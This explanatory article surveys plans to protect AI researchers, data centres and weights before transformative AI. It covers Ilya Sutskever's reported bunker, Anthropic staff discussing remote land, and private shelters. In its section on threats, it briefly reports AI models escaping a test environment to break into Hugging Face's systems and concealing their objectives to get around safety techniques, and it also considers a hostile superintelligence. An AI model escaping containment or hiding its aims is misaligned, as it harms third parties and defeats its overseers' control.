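# Plans to protect AI researchers, laboratories and computing facilities before transformative AI arrives

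## What would be protected, from whom, and why before transformative AI

Some of the people building advanced AI expect its arrival to put them in danger. They and others have proposed ways to protect the developers, including shelters, remote land, bodyguards, research sites under government guard, and data centres that could withstand an attack. The proposals differ a good deal in cost and seriousness, but they all assume that the danger will be worst at about the time the technology succeeds, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

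Fortune (2025) reported that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing human-level AI, because governments everywhere would want it. This is a strange plan for a developer, since makers of a new drug or aircraft do not usually expect to need a hiding place when it works. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a post from the same year, Sutskever and two other OpenAI leaders said their first reason for building such a technology was that it would lead to a much better world. The two positions are compatible, because a technology can do great good and still make the period around its arrival dangerous for whoever holds it. Whether protecting the holder makes anyone else safer is a separate and harder question.

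### What is supposed to arrive, and when

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because this definition depends on AI's effects, nobody could be sure that AI was transformative until those effects had begun to show. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, expects AI to have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻).

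Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people can do, but developers define it differently. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing a system by training it only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system that did most office work very well could meet OpenAI's definition and still fail Hassabis's test.

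Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Developers most often talk about reaching it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help.

AI developers say AGI is either close or already here. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Hassabis disagreed, and in October he put AGI two to three years away, in about 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala) also cites a January 2025 forecast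 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) also quotes him as far from confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people.

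These claims call for some caution because everyone making them has something to sell. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) argues that AGI has become a marketing term, and Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Kanchwala fairly points out that the definitions differ and that agreement on a number does not prove it right. This vagueness matters for planning protection because a deadline of "before AGI" has no clear date. It has already passed if Brockman is right, and is about two years away if Hassabis is.

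### People, buildings and compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. At the start they are more or less random, and the model can do nothing useful. During a training run, computers show the model vast amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from what it should have been, and adjust the weights a little to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, often for months. The finished weights are a large computer file, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

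People in the field use "compute" to mean the machines that do this work, which are specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A data centre is a large building, or a group of them, filled with computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. According to Fried, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, in the largest training run in the company's history. Chips of that class draw more than a kilowatt each, so by a rough estimate a run of that size needs well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average.

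Compute is scarce, and more money would not quickly fix that. In April 2026 Hassabis called it the biggest bottleneck on the way to AGI, 澎湃新闻 reported. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and buyers have usually reserved the output long in advance. Manufacturers build large transformers and switchgear to order, which can take years, and a new site also needs a grid connection. A company that lost a major data centre could wait years for a replacement, even if it ordered one immediately.

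A company that lost its head office could rent another within weeks; the office matters because of the people inside it and the systems their computers can reach. Sites that can power and cool a frontier training run, which produces a model among the most capable of its time, are harder to replace. There are few of them, they are too big to hide, and a company may do its most important work at only one or two.

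The scarcity of people is the hardest of the three to assess. Few researchers have led a frontier training run, partly because they can only learn by doing it, and only a handful of companies own enough chips to let anyone try. Experience is valuable because a wrong decision in the second month can waste the months that follow. But this does not make any particular scientist irreplaceable. For example, OpenAI went on to train Astra after Sutskever left.

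AI models are also taking over some of the researchers' work. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and in September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. If this trend continues, the researchers' strategic value will fall as AGI gets nearer, and the value of chips and weights will rise. A plan that made sense in 2023, when losing a few key people might have stalled a project, may now protect the wrong thing. Researchers still have a right to be safe at work, but that is a reason to provide guards and good locks for all staff, including receptionists.

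### Five sources of danger

A rival state might want to copy an AI system or to stop its rival from having one. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, argued in September 2026 that if the Chinese pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". An official in Beijing who believed the same about the Americans would have a strong motive to interfere. In November, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia chips without approval for export to China had ended up in at least two data centres with links to Megaspeed, a company that the United States has blacklisted. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises the report. This is evidence of demand for compute, but not that any state would attack a laboratory to get it.

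A developer's own government can use the law against it without having to break in. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Government lawyers argued in March that Anthropic posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the company's prospectus. The episode only partly fits Sutskever's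 fear. The department wanted the technology on its own terms, but when it could not get those terms, the government dropped the company as a supplier rather than seizing anything.

Violent individuals and small groups need far fewer resources than a state, and a home address may be enough, as the 2026 attacks on Altman's home showed. This category should not include everyone who dislikes the companies. Protests like the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in July 2026 are not security threats, and neither is criticism like that reported in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026), where researchers said the leading companies were racing ahead while safety fell behind.

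War and general disorder can harm developers even if nobody targets them. Strikes in 2026 hit data centres in the Gulf. AI itself could also cause disorder, and Anthropic warned investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that erode trust and destabilise the geopolitical order. Someone who stocks a remote house with food is mostly preparing for a long failure of supplies, power or policing, rather than an attack by a particular enemy.

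Another possible threat is the AI system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. In a post that Curi and colleagues quote, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check. The Hugging Face break-in is better established, but it shows only that models can escape environments built to contain them and do damage elsewhere.

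A measure that works against one of these dangers can be useless against another. Bodyguards may stop an armed attacker, but they cannot stop a court order, a missile, or someone copying a file. A shelter could keep scientists alive through months of disorder, but it would offer little protection from a government that knows its location and can wait outside. Strict limits on what a company's computers can send out are unusually useful because they help against both spies and an AI system trying to escape.

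Some measures protect against one threat but increase the risk from another. Spreading the chips over many sites prevents a single strike from destroying them all, but if each site holds a copy of the model weights, there are more places to steal them from. Military guards keep foreign agents out but make the developer more dependent on its own government. A computing system designed to survive the loss of any one part could be harder to shut down quickly, which its operators would want to do if the AI itself were the danger. A proposal to secure laboratories therefore needs to specify what it would protect and from whom.

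### The argument for acting early

The case for putting protection in place before transformative AI arrives can be laid out in five steps.

1. As AI approaches or passes human ability, people outside the companies come to see it as a decisive prize. This is an assumption. It requires outsiders to recognise the moment, when insiders cannot agree on whether it has come.
2. The incentive to seize the technology or stop it peaks at about that time. Earlier there is less to take, and later its owner may be too strong to challenge. This is also an assumption, and the one on which the timing depends.
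3. Somebody acts on the incentive by going after people, buildings or chips. This is a third assumption, since an adversary might prefer to hire the staff away, copy the weights or pass a law.
4. Protection takes years to build. This is true of some measures and false of others.
5. Developers or governments should therefore start before the prize is visible. The conclusion follows only if the protection would work against whoever actually comes, and if building it does not provoke the attack.

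Step 2 looks weaker after 2026 than it did in 2023. The violence at Altman's home and the strikes in the Gulf came before any agreement that AGI had arrived, and Anthropic's dispute with its government was about the use of existing models. If danger builds up gradually, or arrives for unrelated reasons such as a war, protection is still justified, but only for the same reasons as protecting anything else valuable, and with no special deadline.

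Step 4 is hard to reconcile with the forecasts. If a protected site takes three years to plan and build, work that began in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, after Hassabis's range has ended. A company can hire guards or tighten access to its weights within weeks or months. People who expect AGI soon therefore have reason to favour these quick measures and to doubt large construction projects, unless the construction is going ahead anyway. Some of it is, since Revell reports that another 400,000 chips are on their way to join those that trained Astra. Adding protection to a building at the design stage is usually far cheaper than adding it later.

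The other way to gain time is to slow the arrival of transformative AI. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that they prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In September, Bessent had already rejected a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

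## The bunker Ilya Sutskever proposed at OpenAI

In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was speaking to a group of new researchers at OpenAI and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", according to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied. He added that going in would be optional. The Atlantic published an excerpt with the story in May 2025, and Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the passage at length.

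Hao heard about this exchange from one researcher who was present, whom she does not name. Two other sources told her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker, but she does not say that they heard this conversation. Hao interviewed over 90 current and former OpenAI employees, and her book draws on 300 interviews with around 260 people, according to Justin Hendrix, who had her on his podcast. The exact words still rest on one person's memory. Sutskever probably did talk about a bunker more than once, but it is harder to judge how seriously he meant it, because he may have been repeating a joke.

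Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, and another person told Hao that Sutskever by then believed AGI was imminent. But his deadline, the release of AGI, was vague. He had himself called AGI an ambiguous term in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel earlier in 2023, remarking that the average college undergraduate is an AGI. Release is also an odd deadline if the fear is that governments will want the technology, since somebody could take the model as soon as the training run ends.

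Nobody has reported a site, budget, design, capacity or length of stay for the bunker, whether families could come, or any work on it by OpenAI staff. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it is unclear even whom Sutskever meant by "we". If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has already released AGI, and there is no sign that the company built a bunker first.

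### Governments or the AI itself

The only reason Hao gives for the bunker is that governments around the world would surely desire such a powerful technology intensely, and the core scientists working on it would need protection. This explanation appears between Sutskever's quoted remarks but is not itself in quotation marks. Hao seems to be paraphrasing what the researcher remembered Sutskever saying, which is weaker evidence than a direct quotation.

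Many readers instead came away thinking that Sutskever wanted to hide from the AI. Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence* described a plan to shield key scientists from threats posed by AGI. NDTV's *OpenAI Co-Founder's Doomsday Bunker Plan for AGI Apocalypse Revealed* (2025) said the bunker would protect top researchers from an end-of-the-world "rapture" set off by AGI's release. VICE reported that Sutskever was preparing for the end times and did not mention governments. The BBC was more careful with the facts, but it too took the remark as a sign that people building AI are "deeply afraid of what it could one day do". Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, linked the bunker to tech leaders' fears that uncontrollable AGI would make the present order collapse. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI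 ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, did mention the governments in the text, although the headline was about machines becoming smarter than man.

NDTV and Windows Central merged the bunker remark and a separate remark about a "rapture" into a single plan. The confusion probably started with the word "rapture", which in some Christian teaching means the moment when God takes believers up to heaven. Shortly after the bunker exchange, Hao quotes the same researcher as saying that a group of people, including Sutskever, believe that building AGI will bring about a rapture, "literally". This is the researcher's interpretation of what other people believe. Hao does not quote Sutskever using the word, and neither she nor the researcher says that the bunker was for surviving a rapture.

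NDTV and Windows Central also described Hao's new researchers as "key scientists". Al-Sibai wrote in *OpenAI’s Top Scientist Wanted to “Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI”* that the two additional sources were present for the exchange, but Hao reports only that they confirmed Sutskever commonly mentioned a bunker. These small errors all make the remark look more like a formal proposal to senior staff, with several witnesses.

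By then, Sutskever was spending half his time on AI safety, and people around him told Hao that he was both more excited about AI and more afraid of it than before. He could easily have feared both AI and the governments, but his fear of AI does not show that he saw a bunker as protection against it.

The bunker would offer poor protection. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, commented that a bunker would do no good against AGI, though it might help against some other threats, especially in a brief early window. A reader replied that Sutskever seemed to understand this and had the turmoil of the transition in mind. Mowshowitz is surely right about AGI, since a hostile system capable of defeating everyone outside could wait for the people inside to run out of food. His suggestion that a bunker might help in the early window still needs testing.

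### What a bunker could stop

Hao's wording does not single out any government, and how hard it would be to take the scientists depends on which one is meant. A foreign state that wanted OpenAI's scientists in 2023 would have had to seize them in or around San Francisco and get them out of a country with a large police force and the world's most expensive military. States do sometimes abduct people abroad, but it is a hard way to get hold of a technology. The US government would not face these obstacles and would not need to abduct anyone.

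The threat also depends on whether the attacker wants to take the technology or stop it. Hao reports a fear that governments would *desire* AGI. A government that wants the technology has good reason to keep the people who understand it alive, so the matching threats are kidnapping, coercion and theft. Missiles and assassination suit a government that wants to keep the technology from everyone, or at least from its rival. A deep enough shelter could save the scientists from some missiles, but missiles fit a different motive from the one Hao reports.

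Kidnapping is the threat that best fits the stated reason for the bunker. Thick walls and a strong door would only delay a trained team with tools and time, which is useful if help is on the way. Against foreign agents, the police or the army would come, and an hour's delay might be enough. If the US government sent the team, nobody would come. A private bunker on American soil therefore protects against foreign governments only with the US government's support, and hardly protects against the US government at all.

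Gathering the scientists in one bunker could also let an attacker reach all of them in a single operation, and the construction work would have revealed the location well beforehand. Normally the scientists live at different addresses and travel at different times, so an attacker would have to find each of them. A company could reduce this risk by building several small shelters, but that would be more expensive and require vetting more guards.

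A bunker is most useful in a riot, or during a few weeks in which policing and supplies break down. Rioters rarely bring the equipment to open a reinforced door, and they eventually go home. Such events endanger people but are not contests over technology, and leaving town would often protect them just as well. In a longer breakdown, the guards might stop obeying their employer. A billionaire's former bodyguard told a BBC reporter that, in a real catastrophe, the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker. This is one man's account and he may have embellished it, but guards would have less reason to work for wages if money stopped buying things.

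A shelter is useful only while its supplies last, so it suits a danger that will end. Governments would not stop wanting AGI after a month. They might lose the chance to take it if the developer used the system to become too strong to challenge, but the system would have to keep running in the meantime. It would have to run in a data centre rather than the bunker, and in 2023 OpenAI trained its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The scientists would be working over a cable to machines in another company's buildings, and anyone who cut the cable or the power could stop their work without harming them.

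A government could also get what it wanted without going near the bunker:

- It could use the law. A court can order a company to hand over files or stop work, and regulators can put pressure on its suppliers and its bank. The US government kept to legal measures in its dispute with Anthropic.
- It could threaten relatives. A scientist whose parents live abroad is no harder to blackmail from behind a steel door, and admitting spouses and children would cover only part of a family.
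- It could copy the weights, by breaking into the network or recruiting an employee, and would then have no need to kidnap anyone.
- It could disable the data centre, if its aim was to stop the work.

The bunker Sutskever proposed was for scientists, but he was also aware of the risks to model weights and chip supply. In the 2023 interview, Patel asked whether he worried about spies or an attack to get the weights as foreign governments learned what the models could do. Sutskever answered that "you absolutely can't discount that", and that it would be a problem for everyone building the technology. But he also said he was really not worried about the weights leaking, because OpenAI's security people had done a good job. He was more pessimistic about hardware. He expected that if a disaster such as a tsunami struck Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, nobody would be able to get more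 compute for a few years.

The case for the bunker depends on how much the scientists matter, and Sutskever has given evidence on both sides. Patel asked him how much later the deep learning revolution, the advance in neural networks behind today's AI, would have come if Sutskever, Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born. Sutskever guessed about a year, and a modest number of years at most. If the founders of the field were that replaceable, capturing one company's staff would not hold back AI for long, although it could ruin the company. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later conversation with Patel, he argued that AI has moved from an age of scaling, in which companies improved models mainly by making them bigger, back to an age of research. If he is right, good ideas are scarcer than they were in 2023 and the people who have them are more valuable. But a bunker would not stop a rival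 from getting those ideas by hiring these people.

The remark about optional entry suggests that the bunker, as Hao describes it, was a staff safety measure. A voluntary shelter makes sense for that purpose, because adults can decide for themselves which risks to take. It has a serious weakness as a way to keep knowledge from governments, since anyone who stayed at home could be kidnapped or coerced, and would know much the same things as the colleagues inside. A plan designed mainly to protect the technology would have made entry compulsory for the people who knew the most, as some proposals for guarded state laboratories come close to doing. As a safety measure, the bunker looks reasonable for a short and violent crisis, about as long as Mowshowitz's brief early window.

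A more generous interpretation is that Sutskever used "bunker" loosely to mean a secure research site, with computers, guards and strict control over what left the building. Such a site could offer some protection against theft and spying, which a shelter cannot. Hao's account neither supports this interpretation nor rules it out.

### What Sutskever and OpenAI have said since

Sutskever is not reported to have explained the remark publicly. Hetzner and Ivanova wrote that neither he nor OpenAI responded to a request for comment that Fortune sent outside normal hours, and Windows Central reported that he declined to comment. Altman is not known to have commented on the proposal either.

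Sutskever testified under oath on 11 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He was on the stand for about an hour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Neither WIRED's account nor Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) mentions a bunker. This is weak evidence that he never proposed one, because the lawyers had no particular reason to ask. Before the jury came in, the judge had told them that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

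In his testimony, Sutskever confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board voted to do so in November 2023. Reuters reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". So when he told the new researchers about the bunker in the summer of 2023, he already doubted that Altman should be in charge of OpenAI. Hao reports that around the same time, Sutskever told three board members he did not think Altman was the right person to have a finger on the button for AGI. A bunker might have kept governments away from the scientists, but it would not have changed who gave the orders at OpenAI, which on this evidence worried him at least as much.

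Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. In their launch statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), they called safe superintelligence the company's "sole focus" and its entire product road map. The argument Hao attributes to Sutskever ought to apply more strongly there than at OpenAI, which also had a popular chatbot to sell. Yet little is publicly known about how Safe Superintelligence protects its staff, offices or weights, and no known report connects the company with a bunker. It has been adding compute, and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

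## Remote land and private shelters considered by AI company staff

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some early Anthropic employees had discussed land in remote parts of the United States as a retreat in case AI went badly wrong. This was a more private idea than Sutskever's bunker, which OpenAI would build for its scientists. Other outlets retold the story within days, but they disagree about when the discussion took place and how far it got.

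According to Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), the discussions were serious but dated from Anthropic's early days, and they concerned plans rather than a completed purchase. Huxiu's *一边造AI，一边挖地堡，硅谷精英们在怕什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion piece, reports that some early employees are considering land now. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) also describes current activity, with staff "scouting remote properties". Its headline refers to tech workers buying bunkers, but the article mentions no purchase. DoNews' *Anthropic员工秘密筹划AI失控避难预案* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that several early employees are using a private Slack channel to plan hidden refuges. DoNews labels that item as machine-generated, so any details that appear only there are poorly supported.

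The disagreement about timing may come from the ambiguous phrase "early employees discussed buying land". It could mean that people who joined Anthropic early have discussed it at some point, or that they discussed it when the company was new. Anyone retelling the story in another language would have to choose one meaning.

If the story dates from around Anthropic's founding in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it would mostly show what the company's first staff already believed about AI. A search for land in 2026 would suggest that people who work with today's models are frightened enough to spend money. Together, the retellings support only the weaker claim that some early employees talked about remote land as a refuge. They include no buyer, plot or price, and no report that Anthropic itself planned or paid for anything.

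According to DoNews, Anthropic replied that it has more than 3,500 employees with varied views and that such discussions are a normal part of thinking about the ethics of technology. This wording needs the same caution as the rest of the item, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic did not deny that the conversations happened.

### What founders and researchers have bought or built

Technology founders' plans are better documented, though much of the record has little to do with AI. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that his supplies included gold, guns, antibiotics, potassium iodide and Israeli gas masks, and that he had a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to. Dupré presents this stockpile as preparation for an AI catastrophe, but the passage she quotes does not mention AI. Elsewhere in the profile, Altman said the disasters he had in mind were the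 release of a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI, and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

AI was one of Altman's reasons, but his supplies were better suited to the other two. Potassium iodide keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, and a gas mask may help against some airborne germs. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but they treat the bacterial infections that often follow viral ones. When a Wall Street Journal interviewer asked Altman about a bunker in 2023, he said none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong.

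Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai. He called it a "little shelter" and denied it was a doomsday bunker, Dupré writes. According to Huxiu, WIRED found planning documents showing that it would have a passage to the house and an escape hatch. Huxiu also cites an estimate of more than $270 million for the whole project, including the land and all the buildings. Zuckerberg has not linked the space to AI. A hurricane devastated Kauai in 1992, and a rich homeowner there could want a strong basement for that reason alone, although an escape hatch suggests somewhat more than storm planning.

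Other purchases predate the current fear of AI. The investor Peter Thiel bought 193 hectares near Wānaka in New Zealand in 2015, Huxiu reports, but the local council refused him permission in 2022 to build a lodge there. Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook product manager, bought woodland on a small island and equipped it with generators, solar panels and ammunition. The investor Reid Hoffman guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had made some preparation of this kind. Huxiu attributes the earlier purchases to fears of pandemics and unrest, and argues that the newer AI elite is preparing for something more specific. Its examples of the newer preparations are Sutskever's remark and the Anthropic story, which both describe talk rather than purchases.

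The clearest case of someone building a shelter because of AI is "Henry", a much less wealthy man who worked as a researcher at a small AI safety laboratory near San Francisco. Rob Price interviewed him for *Bracing for all-powerful AI*, a Business Insider article that Huxiu republished in Chinese in October 2026. Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years. He was preparing a shelter for himself and his family in case an AI, or someone using one, designed a deadly germ. The shelter was a tent made for growing plants, with several high-grade air filters and three years of food, and he expected to pay less than $10,000 for it. He later turned to buying land in California for a more permanent shelter. Price also describes Fonix, a company founded by Ulrik Horn that offers a ready-made version for $39,000 and has taken advance orders.

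### What a refuge is for

Researchers have mostly studied refuges, which are shelters meant to let humanity recover from a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008) that a small group of survivors could not keep an industrial economy going and might have to start again with hunting and simple farming. He suggested filling a refuge with people who already live that way.

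Karim Jebari, a philosopher, proposed in *Existential Risks* (2015) that societies build underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and permanently occupied. He borrowed the idea from engineering, where designers add safety barriers against failures they cannot predict. Permanent occupation makes sense because an unforeseen disaster may leave nobody time to get to a refuge.

Nick Beckstead was more doubtful. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), he argued that a refuge makes a decisive difference only in the narrow range of disasters that kill almost everybody outside, spare the people inside and leave them a world in which they can rebuild. Submarine crews, staff in government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of this protection at no extra cost.

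Keeping a few people alive in a private shelter is easier, but Beckstead's reasoning also applies. The shelter is worth having if the danger would probably kill its owners at home, cannot get inside the shelter, and ends before the supplies run out.

### An engineered pandemic

Henry's tent is well suited to protecting against airborne germs. A fan pushes air in through the filters and keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any small gap instead of in. Henry chose HEPA filters, each of which removes at least 99.97% of particles of the size that is hardest to catch. Two in series would in theory let through fewer than one in ten million of these particles. In practice the weak points are the seals, the door and the fan. The fan must run continuously for as long as the danger lasts, so the occupants need their own electricity, although a few solar panels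 and a battery could supply a small fan.

Food is easier to store than water. An adult needs roughly 700 kilograms of dry staples for three years, but more than four tonnes of water at the usual emergency allowance of a gallon a day. A family of four would need about 17 tonnes of water, which is too much to keep in a tent, so they would need a well or a way to collect and treat rain, with a pipe that keeps the germ out.

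Three years could well be long enough. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and AI might make this faster. But people outside must still be well enough to make the vaccine. If nobody is, the family has to wait until the germ runs out of people to infect, with no laboratory to tell them when it has. A germ that could live indefinitely in soil or animals would outlast any stockpile.

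Getting in early enough is harder. Someone already infected would bring the germ into the tent, and a designer who wanted to kill as many people as possible would choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. Henry would therefore have to leave his job and seal himself in at the first ambiguous report, and most such reports would be false alarms. Jebari's refuge avoids this problem because it is permanently occupied, but few families would live that way.

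Whole countries can serve some of the same purposes. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, placing Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. An island that closes its borders in time keeps its homes, farms, hospitals and power stations. This also depends on early warning, and a larger population makes it more likely that an infected traveller has already arrived.

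### A war over AI

If one state attacked another's laboratories and data centres with conventional weapons, the danger would be to people who worked or lived nearby. They would need somewhere else to stay and enough supplies for a few weeks. Remote land or a relative's spare room in another city would both serve well.

A nuclear war is much harder to survive. Very few private structures near an explosion would hold. Farther away, the main danger is fallout, the radioactive dust that settles afterwards. A shelter with thick concrete or earth overhead protects well against it. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so it falls to about 1% of its one-hour level after two days and about 0.1% after two weeks. Two weeks underground with food, water and filtered air could therefore save many lives. Henry's tent would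 keep the dust out, but gamma radiation would pass through its walls.

Food shortages could last far longer than the fallout. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Harvests might take most of a decade to recover, so three years of stored food could run out long before they did.

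Location matters more than the building, and remote land is not always safe. The United States keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos under thinly populated parts of Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado, and an enemy would probably target them early. Someone looking for cheap, isolated land could easily buy downwind of a target. The owner also has to be able to reach the shelter. Altman planned to fly to Big Sur, but the US authorities grounded civilian aircraft within hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and would surely do so again. The alternative is a coastal road that landslides often close.

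### A long failure of power and supplies

A cyberattack on the electricity grid, or economic turmoil caused by AI, could stop deliveries for months without hurting anyone directly. Almost any house with a stove, plenty of stored food and its own water would be enough for the first few weeks. Over several months, the household would also need heat, a water pump that works without the grid, and medicines. A person with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without insulin, which must be kept cool and cannot be stored for years.

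After about a year, the occupants of a shelter have to grow their own food. They need seed, tools, decent soil and, above all, experience, because a beginner's first harvest often fails and they would have no food in reserve. Stored petrol goes stale, batteries wear out, and someone will eventually need dental care. Remote land helps in this scenario because food can grow on it, but an ordinary farming village also has land, and its residents already know how to farm it.

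The village also has more people to defend it. García Martínez told The New Yorker that one man could not hold off a mob and would need to form a local militia. That would be easier with neighbours who already liked him, which is a reason to move to the countryside well before a crisis and take part in local life. Someone who bought land as an emergency exit and never visited would arrive with plenty of food but would not know the neighbours.

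The land that Anthropic's staff reportedly discussed would be more useful in this danger than in the other three. The danger is also among the least specific to AI, since a severe solar storm could cause much the same failure and would require the same preparations.

### A hostile superintelligence

Mowshowitz's objection to Sutskever's bunker applies equally to a cabin in Montana. If a superintelligence had already defeated every army and was trying to kill the occupants, they would have to stay hidden from it forever, despite leaving traces such as land records, delivery receipts, phone data and heat visible in satellite images. Even if it were not targeting them, it might still change the Earth's surface in ways they could not survive.

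A shelter could help if the hostile system were weaker than that. The system might release a germ or wreck the power grid, then lose to the survivors or break down once nobody maintained its data centres. The occupants would then be surviving a pandemic or a supply failure, and the shelter would succeed or fail for the reasons above. This is a coherent argument for Henry's tent, since he feared a germ, but it depends on an AI that can kill most of humanity and not the rest. Such a system is possible, but only within a narrow range of ability, and one that kept improving would soon move beyond that range.

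### Shelters for insiders and refuges for humanity

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a shelter is meant to preserve humanity or to protect a particular group. The Korea Daily recalls a plan that came to light in 2023 through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an early investor in Anthropic. People at a foundation linked to FTX had discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there, for use if between 50% and 99.99% of people died, but they never did so. According to FTX's lawyers, the stated aim was to ensure that most effective altruists survived, though the scale of the disaster makes the plan sound like a refuge for humanity. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.) Nauru imports nearly all its food, so it was a poor choice for either purpose.

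A shelter for insiders admits the owner, the owner's family and perhaps some colleagues, whereas a refuge would select people for what they could do after a catastrophe. It would need farmers, nurses, mechanics and people able to have children. Estimates of the number of people required range from about a hundred to several thousand. Hanson's hunters and subsistence farmers would have a stronger claim to a place than almost anyone at a frontier AI company, because the main skill of AI company staff depends on chips and electricity that the survivors would not have.

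Private shelters also depend more on secrecy than a refuge for humanity would. A shelter with food for four is safe only while nobody else knows about it, and Henry would not let Price print his real name. A refuge for humanity would probably need public money, and taxpayers would want to know who had a place and why. Its operators could withhold its exact location, but a secret refuge would be hard to inspect, and survivors elsewhere could not find it when they were ready to rebuild.

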